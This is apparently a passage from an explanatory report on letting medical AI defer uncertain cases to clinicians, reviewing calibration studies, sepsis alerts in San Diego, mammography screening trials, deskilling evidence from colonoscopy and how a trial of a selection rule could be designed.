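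Stated confidence is the easiest uncertainty estimate for a hospital to get, because a user can ask the model for it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash Preview (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) and GPT-4o-mini (2024) with a panel of dermatologists on photographs patients had taken. When the models rated their confidence five out of five, the maximum, Gemini agreed with the panel 67% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 47%.

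Higher confidence ratings went with better agreement, but the ratings hardly varied. On 318 cases, each model's average was between 4.1 and 4.2, and the ratings correlated only weakly with the dermatologists' confidence (0.05 to 0.18). With so little variation, a threshold would tend to defer almost every case or almost none. The paper advises against using these models' stated confidence to decide which cases to defer.

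Results on written questions are somewhat better. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared several models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and, from 2025, the GPT-5 series, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. Claude ranked third in accuracy, but its stated confidence matched its accuracy most closely. Gemini ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. Within the GPT-5 series, larger models were better calibrated.

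Developers can also estimate uncertainty from the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found this more reliable than the confidence the model states, based on 2,487 American exam questions. For GPT-4o, though, the Brier score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. Machcha and colleagues note that OpenAI doesn't reveal these probabilities for its reasoning models, so a hospital can't always use them.

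A third method is to ask a model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. This can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tried the method on clinical problems that the models tested found hard. OpenAI's o1 (2024), DeepSeek-V3 (2024), DeepSeek-R1 (2025) and a Gemini Pro model all had low accuracy and were overconfident.

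Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence has limits too. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested this training on two small models that answer questions about medical images. Their stated confidence still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones when a question required several steps of clinical reasoning.

Newer models may do better, because all the named models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026 and calibration has generally improved with model size. The studies also rely heavily on exam questions, which normally include the information needed to answer them. Some of the weakest results came from the patients' photographs, which are closer to real use.

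### Testing a threshold fixed in advance

None of the imaging studies above took an abstention threshold set at one hospital and applied it unchanged at another. The endoscopy and retina studies ranked the new images by uncertainty and deferred a chosen share, starting with the most uncertain. A hospital can't do this as patients arrive one at a time, because it doesn't yet know how uncertain the model will be about later patients. It has to compare the model's uncertainty for each patient with a threshold chosen beforehand.

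An uncertainty threshold set at one hospital can perform much worse at another. Suppose a threshold defers 200 of 1,000 patients at the hospital that developed it and leaves 40 errors among the other 800, a selective risk of 5%. At a second hospital, a new scanner makes the model more confident, so the same threshold defers only 50 of 1,000 patients and leaves 114 errors among the other 950, a selective risk of 12%. A study that instead deferred the 200 least certain patients at the second hospital would miss the rise in coverage from 80% to 95% and would probably report an error rate below 12%.

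In a convincing test, researchers would fix the model, the threshold, the expected coverage and the highest acceptable selective risk before looking at the new data. They would then run the model at several hospitals with different scanners and patients, and compare its deferrals with deferring the same number of patients at random. They should report errors separately for ill and healthy patients, because the endoscopy ensemble looked accurate but missed many abnormalities.

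If the true selective risk is still 5%, a test on about 180 patients who got an answer from the model and whose outcomes are known would have an 80% chance of ruling out a risk of 10%. Checking the share of missed disease just as precisely takes about 180 such patients who are ill. A clinic where 6% of the patients who get an answer are ill would need to test about 3,000 patients with answers to include that many.

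If a fixed threshold kept to its stated error rate at most of these hospitals, other hospitals could reasonably adopt it and monitor the results. If it failed at many of them, each hospital would need to set its own threshold using local patients with known outcomes, and do so again whenever equipment or treatment changed.

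## Do patients do better when the AI hands cases back?

Whether a selection rule helps patients also depends on who sees the deferred patients and how soon, and few researchers follow patients to that point. In *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026) found that only 8 of 20 evaluations had tested the software live or prospectively.

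### Sepsis in San Diego

COMPOSER, the sepsis model that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate", went live in two San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a patient's risk score crossed the threshold, the nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert. Each nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month. Nurses responded to about 55% of the alerts by saying they would tell a doctor immediately.

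*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* covers 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 treated before the COMPOSER model was introduced and 1,152 in the five months after. In the later group, 9.5% died in hospital. The researchers used earlier trends, the season and how ill the patients were to estimate that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER (interval 9.8% to 13.0%), a difference of about 22 deaths. Staff completed the recommended set of sepsis tests and treatments for 53.4% of patients in the later group, compared with an expected 48.4%.

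More than half of the estimated benefit comes from the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Before COMPOSER, 10.3% of patients died, so the simple before-and-after difference is only 0.8 percentage points, or about nine lives. Some rise was likely, because the five months began in December and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the fall in deaths was statistically significant only at the "safety net" hospital, not at the specialist referral centre. The researchers also had no comparison group from the same months, because all their emergency departments used COMPOSER. The months of staff training that came with the software may have helped by themselves.

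Even if COMPOSER caused the whole fall, the study can't show how much of it came from rejecting unfamiliar cases. The departments went from no COMPOSER alerts to alerts from a version with the rejection step, and nobody ran the model without that step. An indeterminate result doesn't trigger an alert, so rejection could save lives only indirectly, for example if nurses took the remaining alerts more seriously because fewer were false. It could also lead to deaths if a patient with sepsis had an unusual record and nobody got a warning. The study combines deaths among all patients with sepsis, which would hide both effects. It also didn't measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

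### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a second step for patients whose COMPOSER scores fall close to the alarm threshold:

1. If the score is above 0.75, the alarm goes off as before.
2. If it is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the clinical notes for signs of sepsis and of illnesses that resemble it.
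3. A separate calculator ranks these illnesses by how likely they are.
4. The alarm goes off only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds that a bacterial infection is suspected.

The team tested this live on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, of which 139 involved sepsis.

| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
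| Share of alarms that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

In a 20-bed unit, that means a false alarm about every six hours instead of every hour and a half. Two clinicians from the research team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so a doctor would probably have wanted to see them anyway.

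This is an attractive way to handle ambiguous cases because it adds no work for clinicians. The language model was much less useful alone, catching 34% of sepsis cases in an earlier test that used only the notes. But it helps only with patients whose scores are borderline, and a patient with an unfamiliar record can have any score. The comparison also measures alarms, not deaths, so we don't yet know whether patients do better.

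### Mammograms that AI reads alone

Breast screening provides the best evidence, because researchers have tested AI there on hundreds of thousands of women. In three studies, the amount of work radiologists did depended on the AI's confidence or risk score.

The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes the most direct test of an uncertainty threshold, a Dutch simulation by Sarah Verboom and colleagues. Their software estimates the chance of cancer and how uncertain that estimate is. It clears or recalls a woman only when the uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read every other mammogram as usual.

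*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a study of live screening in Germany. The AI tagged mammograms as normal when its confidence was high, and warned radiologists if they were about to clear a highly suspicious one. It gave no assessment of the rest. Radiologists still read every mammogram and chose for each one whether to use the AI.

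MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table's figures for detection, recall and workload come from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses.

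| | Dutch simulation | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 41,469 examinations | 461,818 women | 105,915 women |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | 6.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000, with AI | 23.6 | 37.4 | 22 (first 80,033 women) |
| Recalls per 1,000, without AI | 23.9 | 38.3 | 20 (first 80,033 women) |
| Fewer readings by radiologists | 38% | 57%, if nobody read the confident normals | 44% |

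The Dutch rule saved work without finding more cancers. The AI's AUROC was 0.96 on the examinations where its prediction was classed as certain and 0.87 on the others, so the uncertainty estimate was informative. On the examinations with certain predictions, the AI caught 85.4% of cancers and two radiologists caught 88.9%, a difference of about three cancers. But Verboom and colleagues set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half, all from one screening unit, so the study doesn't show how the rule would perform with a new scanner.

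AI alone would also have made 19% of the recall decisions, and RSNA reports that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. AJMC quotes the team suggesting a more cautious version, in which AI reads alone only when it predicts low risk with high confidence.

In PRAIM, much of the extra detection probably came from the warnings. Of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group, 204 were found after the software flagged images that a radiologist had called normal. Some of the extra cancers may not have been worth finding. The AI group had one more detected cancer per 1,000 women, and 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never become dangerous.

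PRAIM wasn't randomised, and its design had a serious flaw. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing their software, and some read the tagged images with AI, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the control group 6.0. The larger difference in the table depends on statistical weighting to correct for this switching, although the difference held up in several checks.

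The evidence for leaving images unread when the AI is confident they are normal is promising but indirect. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had not read these images, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and the recall rate 15% lower. Radiologists found only 45 of the study's 2,881 cancers among images tagged normal. However, these figures exclude any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed, and such a cancer might not be discovered for years.

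MASAI followed women for long enough to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening visits. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is strong evidence that AI can safely decide how many radiologists read a mammogram in a programme like Sweden's. It doesn't show that fewer women die, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the sorting rule, because the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

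Other programmes may get different results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 meta-analysis, reports that recalls fell by 20% in a Danish programme that introduced AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes such differences to where each programme sets its threshold and how it settles disagreements, and warns that how much work AI saves also depends largely on the threshold.

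### What happens after deferral

Deferral would have done little harm to women in the Dutch study, because two radiologists would have read their mammograms anyway. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, but they would have received the usual care.

Patients in Thailand had a worse experience when Google tested its diabetic retinopathy software there. Emma Beede and colleagues reported in 2020 that the software rejected about a fifth of the eye photographs in the first months, often because nurses had taken them in rooms they couldn't darken. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean another journey and another day off work. Rejecting a blurred image is sensible, but a clinic that does this needs a way to take a better one or a specialist nearby.

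Deferral can also leave clinicians with the cases that take longer to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. If AI handled the 57% tagged normal by itself, reading time would fall by only about 43%. Recalls take much longer than readings. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a January 2026 study, estimates that an increase in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of radiologists' work, more than the programme would save by replacing one of its two readers with AI.

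Clinicians can deal quickly with the cases AI sends them if they have information the AI lacks. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a UK study from March 2026, AI sent 1,345 examinations to senior readers for an extra reading. About 90% took no longer than a routine reading, and the readers dismissed more than half after checking the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not used. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. That is about 122 extra readings per cancer, which seems a reasonable use of their time. However, the AI had flagged these examinations as suspicious, and uncertain ones might take longer.

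There is less evidence on how accurate clinicians are after the AI declines to answer. *OmniMed-Jev* cites a finding that clinicians miss more diagnoses when told that the AI abstained, which suggests that simulations such as CoDoC's are too optimistic.

Clinicians can also be misled when an AI gives no output. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten NHS readers interpreted 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They may have taken the missing prompt as a sign that nothing was wrong. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But COMPOSER carries a similar risk when it shows clinicians nothing about indeterminate patients.

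Showing clinicians an answer that may be wrong, instead of deferring, can do even more damage. In another experiment in the same review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product. Still, withholding an answer that is likely to be wrong could help patients considerably, provided clinicians don't mistake the missing answer for an all-clear.

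### Will doctors keep the skills that excluded patients need?

Feldblyum Le Blevennec (2025), in *Selective Deployment of AI in Healthcare*, responds to Vandersluis and Savulescu that excluding small groups, such as people with rare diseases, could harm them in the long run. These patients would still depend on doctors' own expertise after AI had taken over the care of most others. If doctors then got less practice and hospitals trained fewer people to work without AI, excluded patients could get worse care than they did before AI. Feldblyum Le Blevennec concludes that preserving human expertise is essential to using such algorithms ethically.

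The best-known evidence for this worry comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot polyps, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

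That is a large drop in a short time, perhaps too large to be entirely a loss of skill. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. In their reply to published letters, Budzyń and colleagues described the work as hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

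| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that their study measured skills after the doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. The Polish situation is much closer to selective deployment, where a doctor uses AI for most patients but must work without it for a few. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

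A more relevant counterexample comes from Okumura and colleagues, who, according to Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection in colonoscopies without AI did not decline after AI came into use. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on that study, calls the result reassuring. But doctors may have improved with experience over the study's three years, which could hide some loss of skill from relying on AI.

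Another reply is that a change in skills isn't necessarily harmful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who have reliable help with one task can give more attention to others. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is missing or misleading. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate monitoring of doctors' performance with and without it.

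Selective deployment gives doctors some of this practice automatically, because they still see the deferred patients. That helps when a rule defers 15% of patients, but probably not when it excludes only one patient in a thousand.

How much practice radiologists get also depends on which cases the AI takes. If it took only the examinations confidently classed as normal in PRAIM, radiologists would still see more than 98% of the cancers they found in that study. Under the Dutch rule, the AI would also read the confident positives without a radiologist. Judging from the published cancer rates, about 41% of the cancers were in examinations that no radiologist would have read. The more cautious version that Verboom and colleagues suggest would therefore also do more to preserve radiologists' skills.

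None of these studies followed a patient group excluded from an AI, and colonoscopy for common polyps is a poor stand-in for diagnosing a rare disease. The risk is plausible but unproven, and practice sessions without AI seem an easy precaution.

### A trial of the selection rule itself

To isolate the effect of a selection rule, researchers need to compare the same model with and without it. The most efficient design runs the rule in the background for every patient and randomises only those it flags. There would be three groups:

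- The clinician sees the model's output as usual.
- The software withholds the output and gives no notice.
- The software withholds the output and tells the clinician why.

Comparing the first two groups shows whether withholding the output helps, and comparing the last two shows whether the notice changes clinicians' judgement. The trial should leave out cases where the output would be meaningless, such as a scan of the wrong organ, because no trial is needed to justify withholding it.

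Researchers would count deaths, missed diagnoses, delays and extra visits in every group, including patients who never return for the extra visit. If the rule flags a share *f* of patients, and *d* is the death rate among flagged patients, then

$$\text{deaths avoided per patient} = f\,(d_{\text{shown}} - d_{\text{withheld}})$$

Suppose the rule flags 15% of patients, and withholding the output lowers their death rate from 12% to 10%. That would avoid 3 deaths per 1,000 patients overall. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial would need about 3,800 flagged patients in each of two groups, and would have to screen about 51,000 patients to find them. If the trial instead randomised all patients to a model with or without the rule, and 10% of those without it died, it would need about 310,000 patients, because 85% of them would get the same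 care in either group.

Even the smaller trial would need many hospitals. The two San Diego departments treated 6,217 patients with sepsis in 28 months, so they would take about 19 years to reach 51,000. A trial could be much smaller if it measured something more common than death, such as the time until patients received antibiotics, but the result would be weaker evidence of benefit.

A trial that randomises individual patients would miss the rule's effects on other patients. Fewer false alarms might make nurses respond faster to the remaining alarms, while extra referrals might lengthen the queue for patients the rule never flagged. To measure these effects, researchers would have to randomise whole hospitals to use the model with or without the rule and count outcomes for all the hospitals' patients.

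The trial would also need some hospitals that don't use the AI at all. If doctors do lose skills by relying on AI, patients whose cases it hands back could do worse than if the hospital had never used it, even if withholding the AI's output is better for them than showing it. Only a comparison with doctors who don't use the AI could detect this, and it would have to run for years.
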